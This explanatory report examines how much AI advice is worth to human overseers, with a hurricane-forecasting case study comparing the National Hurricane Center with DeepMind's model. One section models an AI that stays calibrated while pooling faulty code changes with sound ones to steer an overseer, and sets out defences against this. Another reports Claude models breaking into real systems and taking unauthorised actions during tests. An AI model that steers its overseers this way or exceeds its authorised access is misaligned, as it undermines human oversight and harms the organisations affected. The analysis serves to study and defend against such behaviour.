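The relevant theory is Bayesian persuasion, which studies how someone who controls information can influence a rational person's decision. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants convictions. He chooses how to investigate but must by law report the result honestly.

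If the investigation revealed the whole truth, the judge would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor gets more convictions with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three sevenths of the innocent ones. It points to guilt in 60% of cases, and half of those defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The judge knows exactly how the investigation works and still convicts 60% of defendants. She reaches the right verdict 70% of the time, the same as if she had acquitted everyone without an investigation.

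An AI could do the same to the payments overseer. Suppose it knows exactly which 100 of the 1,000 changes are faulty, and it knows that the overseer's threshold is 2%. It gives these reports:

| Stated probability | Changes | Faulty | Overseer's action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.96% | 918 | 18 | Release |
| 100% | 82 | 82 | Hold |

The AI has pooled 18 faulty changes with the 900 sound ones. A nineteenth would have raised the group's risk above 2%, and the overseer would have held the whole group. Both stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so the AI is perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score is 0.018, far better than adviser A's 0.058.

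The overseer pays 82C for the held changes and 900C for the 18 faults, a total of 982C. Holding everything would cost 1,000C, so V is 0.02. There is a gain only because the AI can't pool a fraction of a change. A's V is 0.33, although A has much less information. The AI did not aim at the internal-tool overseer's threshold, and that overseer would pay only 118C with the same reports, less than with A or B.

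Calculating the value of the advice at the overseer's own threshold therefore shows that it is nearly worthless, which isn't apparent from the Brier score. The calculation can't show why, because an honest AI that couldn't tell the 18 faulty changes from the sound ones would leave exactly the same record.

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor can't conceal or distort the result. An AI isn't bound in this way, but a calibration check can have the same effect. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) models a forecaster who makes repeated predictions for a user. The user trusts the forecasts as long as they have matched past frequencies, and otherwise penalizes the forecaster. If the penalty is high enough and the process being forecast is statistically stable, an informed forecaster's best long-run payoff equals what a sender like the prosecutor could achieve.

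Their weather example shows that requiring calibration stops forecasters from sounding too certain, but still lets them reveal less than they know. Each day's weather is the same as the previous day's with 80% probability, so an honest forecaster says 80% after rain and 20% after a dry day. Another forecaster says 60% after two thirds of the wet days and a third of the dry ones, and 40% otherwise. Both are calibrated in the long run. A third, who says 100% after rain and 0% after a dry day, fails the test.

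The motive can be commercial. Jain and Perchet describe a financial website that earns money from the time users spend on it. The true chance that the market will be in a good state is always 5% or 95%, but users who hear such a clear forecast soon leave. For some weights on reputation and time spent, the site does best by announcing 15% or 85%, and its forecasts remain calibrated.

Calibration still gives the overseer some protection. Jain and Perchet prove that someone who acts on calibrated forecasts does at least as well in the long run as with any single fixed action, such as always holding. Such steering can therefore remove the value of advice, but it can't push V below zero. Judging the forecaster by past payoffs instead is no safer, because against a common class of learning rules, an informed forecaster can do at least as well as under the calibration test, and sometimes better.

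These results concern idealised forecasters, and none shows that an existing AI behaves this way. The software example also assumes the AI has perfect knowledge. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) gives one reason to expect less in practice. It finds conditions under which a sender with no binding obligations can still get the full benefit of persuasion, but these conditions may fail if the sender sometimes has no evidence. They would fail in the software example, where the AI's ideal policy never leads the overseer to hold a sound change.

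### What the overseer can do about steering

Steering gains the AI only 18 more releases than honest reporting but raises the overseer's cost by 882C. Because the AI gains so little, a small risk of losing other releases can be enough to make honesty its best policy. The table shows the results when the AI adapts its reports to each of the overseer's policies. The last column gives the cost of the same policy with adviser A, which is honest but less well informed.

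| Overseer's policy | Faulty changes released by the steering AI's overseer | Expense with steering AI | Expense with A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% threshold, known to the AI | 18 | 982C | 700C |
| 2% threshold, which the AI knows only to be between 1% and 3% | 9 | 541C | 700C |
| Hold unless the stated risk is zero | 0 | 100C | 1,000C |
| 2% threshold, but hold a random 3% of changes unless the stated risk is zero | 0 | 100C | 709C |
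| Review whenever a review is worth its price of 0.1C | 4 | 296C | 500C |

If the overseer keeps the threshold private, the AI has to guess how many faulty changes it can pool with the 900 sound ones. If it pools too many, the overseer holds the whole group. An AI that thinks every threshold from 1% to 3% is equally likely does best to keep the faulty share just below 1%, so it includes only nine faulty changes.

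Keeping the threshold secret from the AI offers only limited protection. Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion*, study a sender who knows which facts make the receiver more willing to accept an offer, but not how willing the receiver is. Such a sender can always get within 1/e, or about 37 percentage points, of the acceptance rate it could achieve with full knowledge. Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues (2016), in *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver*, find that a receiver with a private threshold may learn nothing, everything or something in between, depending on what the sender chooses to disclose.

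A secret threshold may also leak through the overseer's decisions. In *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026), a sender who doesn't know the receiver's private information can learn to persuade over many rounds, and the sender's average shortfall shrinks towards zero. Keeping the threshold secret also means the company loses some of the benefits of publishing it, though it could still show the threshold to inspectors while keeping it from the AI and its developer.

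Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that if a receiver could commit to the sender's least favourite action whenever any doubt remained, the sender would have to reveal everything. Under this rule, the payments overseer would hold every change unless the AI said the risk was zero. The rule works perfectly against an AI that knows everything, but it makes an honest and uncertain adviser like A worthless.

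Applying the strict rule to a random 3% of changes is much cheaper. The AI's group of 918 would lose about 28 releases, more than the 18 it gains by pooling, so the AI now gets more changes released by reporting honestly. With A, the rule costs only 9C per 1,000 changes. But the deterrent assumes that the AI cares equally about every release and can identify sound changes with certainty. It may not deter an AI with a strong interest in one particular change.

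**Finer reports.** The overseer can check calibration separately for different kinds of change. Suppose 12 of the 18 pooled faults are among 118 changes to the refund code. The true risk is then about 10% for those changes and 0.75% for the other 800. Holding the refund changes would cut the expense from 982C to 500C. This check can find only differences the overseer thinks to look for, and each group needs its own record of about 150 clean cases at a 2% threshold.

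**Independent advice.** Steering leaves the overseer almost indifferent between releasing and holding, and more information is most useful at that point. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that even a little extra evidence would benefit the judge after the investigation points to guilt. If the engineer reviewed all 918 pooled changes, the total expense would fall to 370C, including 92C for the reviews.

An AI that expected the reviews would do best to change its reports. The engineer wrongly warns about 10% of sound changes, so the AI gets fewer releases when changes are reviewed. It can avoid reviews by keeping the pooled group's risk below 0.45%, which means including at most four faulty changes. The overseer's cost is then 296C with no reviews, but the overseer has to remain willing to review.

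Using A's probabilities as a second opinion would also lower the expense to about 454C, before paying for A, if the choice of the 18 faults had nothing to do with A's ratings. Two systems trained to get changes accepted might share the same bias, so the overseer should choose a second adviser with no stake in releases.

Review is the most dependable of these policies because it saves money whether or not the AI is steering. The company should also remove any motive to steer where it can, for example by not paying the developer for each accepted change. In the model of Kolotilin and colleagues, the sender discloses more when its interests are closer to the receiver's, but Kamenica and Gentzkow show that in some settings closer interests reduce communication.

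### Whether a test record carries over to deployment

A good record is useful only if the AI behaves in deployment as it did when it earned the record. The river classifier's error rate rose sharply at new stations because the data were different. An AI agent's behaviour may also depend on whether it treats a situation as real.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions said that the exercise was a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. The models were running without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released models. Anthropic had seen no warning of misbehaviour this serious in its audits before release. Those audits had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had mixed signs of simulation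 and reality and could not be solved within its permitted scope.

The models responded to different information. Making the situation look more real had little effect on Claude Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but treated the attack as authorised. When Anthropic re-ran parts of that incident, the model continued to engage with the company's system in about 69% of runs. With added evidence that the company was real, the figure was 67%. A notice that access was not permitted lowered it to 23%, and an explicit instruction from the operator lowered it to zero. A test that varied only how real the target looked would have missed the larger effect of telling the model that access was not permitted.

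Anthropic then built a simulated version of the task. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These figures are poor estimates of how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use, because the automated tester was trying to provoke it and nobody knows how often similar conditions arise in deployment. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was fake, so the simulation can't show what they would have done if they had concluded that it was real.

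A model's statements about its own beliefs are not conclusive evidence of what it believes. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gave a first account in July. According to the September assessment, that account relied too heavily on the models' statements that they were in a simulation. Anthropic now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards that conclusion. It also describes the models as reckless in pursuing their tasks, but found no goals beyond those tasks and no attempt to evade oversight. The incidents are therefore evidence that tests can miss dangerous behaviour, but not that AI advisers steer their overseers.

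Small differences in test scores can also matter more than they seem. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now thinks leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually poor behaviour.

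Anthropic was assessing its own models, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, is investigating independently. Configuration errors also can't explain every such incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

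More tests of the same kind can't close this gap. Suppose an AI passes 3,000 tests without a failure, which puts the 95% upper bound on its failure rate at 0.1%. If 1% of real cases are of a kind the tests never included, and the AI fails half of those, its failure rate in deployment is at least 0.5%. The payments team should treat a test record as a reason to begin a limited trial and count clean cases from its own releases. Until it has enough of them, the team has to protect against a very large loss by limiting what the AI can affect, and it should check that those limits work.

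## A worked case: hurricane forecasters and Google DeepMind's model

Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) have to decide how far to follow an AI that now predicts hurricane paths better than they do. Unlike most overseers, they find out how good every forecast was, including the ones they rejected, so the quality of the AI's advice is well documented, although its value is not.

### How forecasters make the official forecast

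Every six hours, NHC forecasters predict the location of each active storm's centre and the strength of its winds at eight times from 12 to 120 hours ahead. They start from the output of many models. Some solve the physical equations of the atmosphere, and some rely on statistics from past storms. Others, called consensus models, combine the other models' forecasts. The simplest consensus models average them, while one called HCCA weights each model by its past performance and corrects its biases.

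NHC first used AI weather models in its operations in 2025. According to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, NHC worked directly with Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, on a hurricane model. Forecasters tested the model, then began using it during the season alongside their other models. The DeepMind model starts from the European centre's estimate of the current weather and predicts how it will develop from patterns in past weather and storms, without solving the physical equations. It produces an ensemble of forecasts, and NHC verifies the ensemble's average.

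The verification covers only guidance available to forecasters before their deadline. A new run of the main American physics model finishes about an hour after NHC issues its forecast, so forecasters use the previous run, shifted to match the storm's present position. In principle, then, forecasters could often have issued the AI's forecast in place of their own, although output from some AI models did not always arrive on time in 2025.

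### The official figures for 2025

Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report*, compared the official forecasts with DeepMind's for the same storms and times. These are the average track errors, in nautical miles (one is 1.15 ordinary miles):

| Hours ahead | Atlantic: NHC | Atlantic: DeepMind | Eastern Pacific: NHC | Eastern Pacific: DeepMind |
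| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 18.0 | 18.3 |
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

In the Atlantic, the AI's errors were 15–18% lower from one to three days ahead, but this advantage was gone by day five. In the eastern Pacific, the two had equal errors for the first day and a half, after which the AI's were lower, by 27% at four days and 22% at five.

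Cangialosi and colleagues describe the AI's Atlantic lead as slight. They compared forecasts by skill, the percentage by which a forecast's error is lower than that of a simple model based only on the storm's recent behaviour and the behaviour of past storms. At 72 hours, the official forecast had a skill of 72% and the AI 77%. This five-point gap means the AI's error was 18% lower than the official forecast's, since the two errors were 23% and 28% of the simple model's.

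The intensity errors, in knots of wind speed, look quite different:

| Hours ahead | Atlantic: NHC | Atlantic: DeepMind | Eastern Pacific: NHC | Eastern Pacific: DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 6.1 | 7.1 | 5.4 | 6.3 |
| 24 | 9.3 | 9.4 | 7.9 | 8.6 |
| 48 | 13.1 | 12.3 | 10.3 | 11.5 |
| 72 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| 96 | 17.2 | 17.3 | 14.5 | 15.9 |
| 120 | 20.4 | 21.9 | 14.2 | 16.7 |

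The two were close in the Atlantic after the first 12 hours. In the eastern Pacific, the forecasters did better at every lead time.

The evidence is least certain for the longest forecasts. The five-day track figures rest on 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the eastern Pacific, and many of these are successive forecasts of the same storm, whose errors tend to be correlated. The comparison also leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific, because the AI was not yet available.

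### The 2026 season

The AI's lead in forecasting storm tracks seems to have grown in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports figures that James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, compiled for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September. DeepMind's track errors were as much as 30% lower than the official forecast's at five days. Its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as NHC's, and HCCA's were the most accurate.

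Some of that growth may be due to where the storms formed. In the 2025 tables, the AI's lead at five days was only 6% with the two basins pooled, but already 22% in the eastern Pacific alone. The Atlantic was unusually quiet in 2026. According to WeatherNation's *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up* (2026), its first hurricane did not form until 7 October, while the eastern Pacific had 20 named storms. Franklin's figures therefore probably give more weight to the eastern Pacific, where the AI was already strongest.

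The Atlantic's only hurricane of the year, Isaias, struck near Destin, Florida, on 9 October. Conventional models had at first predicted a track towards south-eastern Louisiana. Lowry (2026) reports in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* that the main American and European physics-based ensembles also predicted landfall at least 24 hours too late, while DeepMind's model, three days ahead, predicted the time to within a few hours. The analysis came from HurriLab, a company Hogsett founded after leaving NHC. NHC's blended forecast predicted the storm's strength better than DeepMind's model did, according to Meszaros (2026) in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*.

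In mid-October, Franklin's preliminary figures still showed DeepMind's model was more accurate than the official track forecast across the Atlantic and Pacific. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), published on 24 November, counts ten named Atlantic storms, so even the final Atlantic figures will come from a small sample. NHC published its 2025 verification at the end of March, so the official errors for 2026 will probably appear around the same time next year.

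### The case for following the AI's track more closely

Forecasters who combine several models can always give one of them all the weight, so the most accurate weighting should on average produce an official track at least as good as DeepMind's. The official track was worse at most lead times in 2025, so in hindsight forecasters gave the AI too little weight. That was reasonable in the model's first season, when it had no operational record, but it is harder to justify now that the AI has led for a second year.

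NHC has been slow to acknowledge this in public. In the National Weather Service interview, which appeared before the final 2025 figures, Hogsett urged people to focus on the official forecast, saying it was more skilful and consistent than any individual model. The verification does not support that claim for track, where DeepMind was more accurate than the official forecast at seven of the eight lead times in the Atlantic and six in the eastern Pacific.

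NHC could defer more to DeepMind's model without copying it, by taking the model's track as the starting point and asking forecasters to record a reason for each large departure from it. NHC could then easily measure the value those departures added, in the same way as for any other override.

There are two good reasons for caution. First, DeepMind's model keeps changing, so last year's record partly reflects an earlier version. In September 2025 Google updated the software that locates storms in the model's output, and for 2026 it enlarged the maximum ensemble from 50 members to 1,000. Second, different kinds of model make different errors, so a good blend can be more accurate than the best model in it. At five days in the Atlantic in 2025, the HCCA blend had an average track error of 162.4 nautical miles, lower than both DeepMind's and the official forecast's.

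### Steadiness between updates

NHC aims for consistency between forecasts as well as low error. Models can swing back and forth from one run to the next, so forecasters usually move the official track gradually until they are confident that a shift is real. According to Local 10, NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy this way because officials rely on the forecast for decisions such as large evacuations. NHC's director, Michael Brennan, told Meszaros that continuity is one of the main things human forecasters provide.

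Suppose a forecaster moves the official landfall point halfway towards the model's latest position at each six-hourly update. If the model jumps 100 miles east and stays there, the official forecast moves 50 miles at the first update and has moved 94 miles after 18 more hours. If the model jumps back at the next run, the official forecast is never more than 50 miles from where it started. Smoothing therefore helps when most jumps are noise, but does harm when most of them reflect new information about the storm.

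Past forecasts can show whether the AI's track shifts too much or the official track shifts too slowly. If the AI's shifts tend to reverse, averaging its last few runs would make it steadier and more accurate, and a computer could do that without a forecaster. If the official track tends to keep shifting in the same direction, the forecasters are adjusting it too slowly.

In the basic cost-loss model, steadiness has no value because a user makes one decision and needs only the latest probability. It becomes valuable when decisions are expensive to reverse or when people stop trusting a forecast that keeps changing, and both are plausible for evacuations.

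Cangialosi and colleagues found that from 2023 to 2025 the official four- and five-day track forecasts were more accurate and steadier than HCCA and the American, European and British global models. The official forecasts were also steadier than a simple consensus, and about as accurate. The comparison did not include DeepMind's model, so the evidence that its forecasts jump around too much comes mainly from Hurricane Lowell, which sideswiped the Hawaiian islands of Kauaʻi and Niʻihau in September 2026.

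DeepMind's average track error for Lowell was substantially lower than NHC's. But its forecasts of the storm's position at its closest approach to Hawaii jumped erratically before settling farther east, while NHC's official forecasts moved east gradually. Franklin thought the official forecast converged on the correct track faster and was more consistent about timing. The average error covers forecasts from the storm's whole track, but people in Hawaii cared about one part of it, so the official forecast may have been more useful to them despite its larger average error.

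### What forecasters add on intensity

The case for human adjustments is stronger for wind speed. The best example is Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025 at Category 5, the highest on the scale. Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* gives preliminary figures of 93 deaths across the Caribbean and $8.8 billion of damage in Jamaica. DeepMind's track forecasts for Melissa were as good as NHC's or slightly better, but NHC's wind speed forecasts had lower errors than every model's up to four days ahead. NHC predicted a Category 4 hurricane over western Jamaica five days before landfall, when Melissa was still a weak tropical storm, and gave nearly three days' notice of a Category 5 landfall.

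NHC also did better than the models in 2025 at predicting rapid intensification, an increase in wind speed of at least 30 knots in 24 hours. NHC used the critical success index, which divides the number of correct predictions of rapid intensification by the number of cases in which it was predicted, occurred or both. The index counts a miss and a false alarm equally. For a town in the storm's path, a miss is probably much worse, so the ranking could differ for that town. DeepMind's ensemble gave the best probabilities of rapid intensification two to three days ahead but did poorly at shorter range, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game*.

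Forecasters need a separate record of a model's accuracy for each quantity they predict, as the European centre's AI model shows. In 2025 its track errors were lower than the official forecast's, but its intensity forecasts had no skill. Its training data came from a coarse reconstruction of past weather, and training to minimise the average error led it to weaken hurricanes too quickly. DeepMind avoided this by including recorded hurricane intensities in its model's training data. In August 2026 the European centre introduced a correction for its model's single forecast, but not yet for the ensemble. In tests on 2025 storms, the correction cut the intensity error to a third of its previous size.

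In *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions* (November 2026), Azizi, Tam and colleagues tried to measure what forecasters know beyond the numerical data. NHC publishes a written discussion with each forecast, explaining the observations, the models and the forecaster's reasoning. The researchers used data on 637 storms from 2002 to 2023 and trained models to predict changes in intensity from 13 measurements of each storm and its surroundings, with and without the text of the discussion. For storms in 2022 and 2023, adding the text cut the average error in 24-hour wind forecasts by 10%, from 9.89 to 8.90 knots. The improvement remained statistically clear when they allowed for the similarity of forecasts for the same storm.

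The discussions therefore contain useful information, but that information may not be human judgment. Forecasters also describe what other models predict, and a system that reads the text can use those descriptions. The discussions had a further advantage because they came out at least three hours later than the other data, and Azizi and colleagues warn against treating the results as a guide to operations. The test storms also occurred before NHC began using DeepMind's model. A study that added the discussions to DeepMind's own forecasts would provide much better evidence on whether forecasters should defer to the model, and it would need to cover track as well as intensity.

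### Two forecasts that are not independent

NHC's official forecast has used DeepMind's as an input since 2025, so comparing the two doesn't show how forecasters working without the model would compare with it. NHC's 2025 track forecasts for the eastern Pacific were its most accurate on record at most lead times. That accuracy may be due partly to the AI and partly to storms that were easier than usual to predict.

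The same complication applies to Melissa. In an early summary of the season, *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview*, Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin (2025) wrote that better regional models and the new AI ensembles had made forecasters confident enough to issue more aggressive intensity forecasts, and gave Melissa as an example. The AI may therefore have helped the forecasters produce forecasts more accurate than its own.

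If forecasters follow the AI more closely, the gap between the two will shrink, and a gap of zero would show only that they were copying it. The AI also depends on conventional forecasting, because it starts each forecast from an analysis made with the European centre's physics-based system.

NHC could find out what the forecasters and the AI each contribute by having forecasters write down a track and intensity before they see the AI's output, at least for a random sample of forecasts. The forecasters could then look at the AI's output and issue the official forecast as usual, so the public would lose nothing, though the extra step might take forecasters a little time.

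### What a smaller track error is worth

Mean track error measures forecast quality. A rough calculation with invented costs shows how much a lower error might be worth, and how unsteady forecasts could cancel the gain.

Suppose a storm is heading straight for a long, straight coast and is three days away. Evacuating each nautical mile of coast costs C. Failing to evacuate a mile that turns out to be within 30 nautical miles of the storm's centre costs 20C. Officials should therefore evacuate wherever the chance of this is above 5%. Suppose also that forecast errors follow the same bell curve in every direction, with the Atlantic averages for 2025:

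| | NHC | DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average track error at three days | 81 nautical miles | 67 nautical miles |
| Coast to evacuate | 266 nautical miles | 232 nautical miles |
| Coast hit without evacuation, on average | 2.8 nautical miles | 2.3 nautical miles |
| Total expected cost | 323C | 277C |

With a perfect forecast, the total cost would be 60C. The AI's 18% lower error cuts the total cost by 46C, or 14%, with fewer people evacuated and fewer caught unprepared.

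If the forecast shifts along the coast after officials have ordered the evacuation, they can't recover what they have already spent, and each nautical mile of shift can add another mile to evacuate. If the AI's track shifted 46 nautical miles further than the official one after the order, its whole advantage could disappear. Average track errors don't show whether it would usually shift that much further, so that would have to be measured separately.

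A proper comparison of value would need four kinds of record:

- what an evacuation costs in each place, and how that depends on the notice people get
- the losses an evacuation can prevent, which are mainly deaths and injuries, since the wind destroys buildings whether or not people have left
- the decisions officials took, when they took them, and which forecasts they had seen
- the probability of dangerous conditions at each place according to each forecast.

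Researchers could then calculate relative economic value for communities with different costs. They would still have to estimate what officials would have done with the other forecast, because each evacuation happens only once.

The National Hurricane Center publishes the errors of individual Atlantic forecasts back to 1970, which would help with the weather data for this work. Records of evacuation decisions are harder to find, partly because there are few such decisions. No hurricane made landfall in the United States in 2025, so that year's track errors had little to do with American hurricane evacuations.

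The probabilities matter because the forecast cone is a poor guide for a cautious official. NHC sizes the cone's circles to contain two thirds of its errors over the previous five years, so the storm's centre ends up outside about a third of the time. An official with a threshold of 5% would often need to act even when their area is well outside the cone. NHC also issues probabilities of strong winds at particular places, currently based on 1,000 simulated versions of each storm. Google and NOAA are experimenting with DeepMind's ensemble as a source for these wind probabilities. If the ensemble's probabilities prove reliable, NHC could keep a steady official track for communication and still give officials the AI's probabilities to compare with their thresholds.

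Until such evidence exists, forecasters should treat track and intensity differently. For track, they should start from DeepMind's forecast and depart from it only with a reason. Keeping the track steady from one forecast to the next is an acceptable reason if they record how far they moved it and why. For intensity, they have not yet seen results that would justify giving up their own adjustments.
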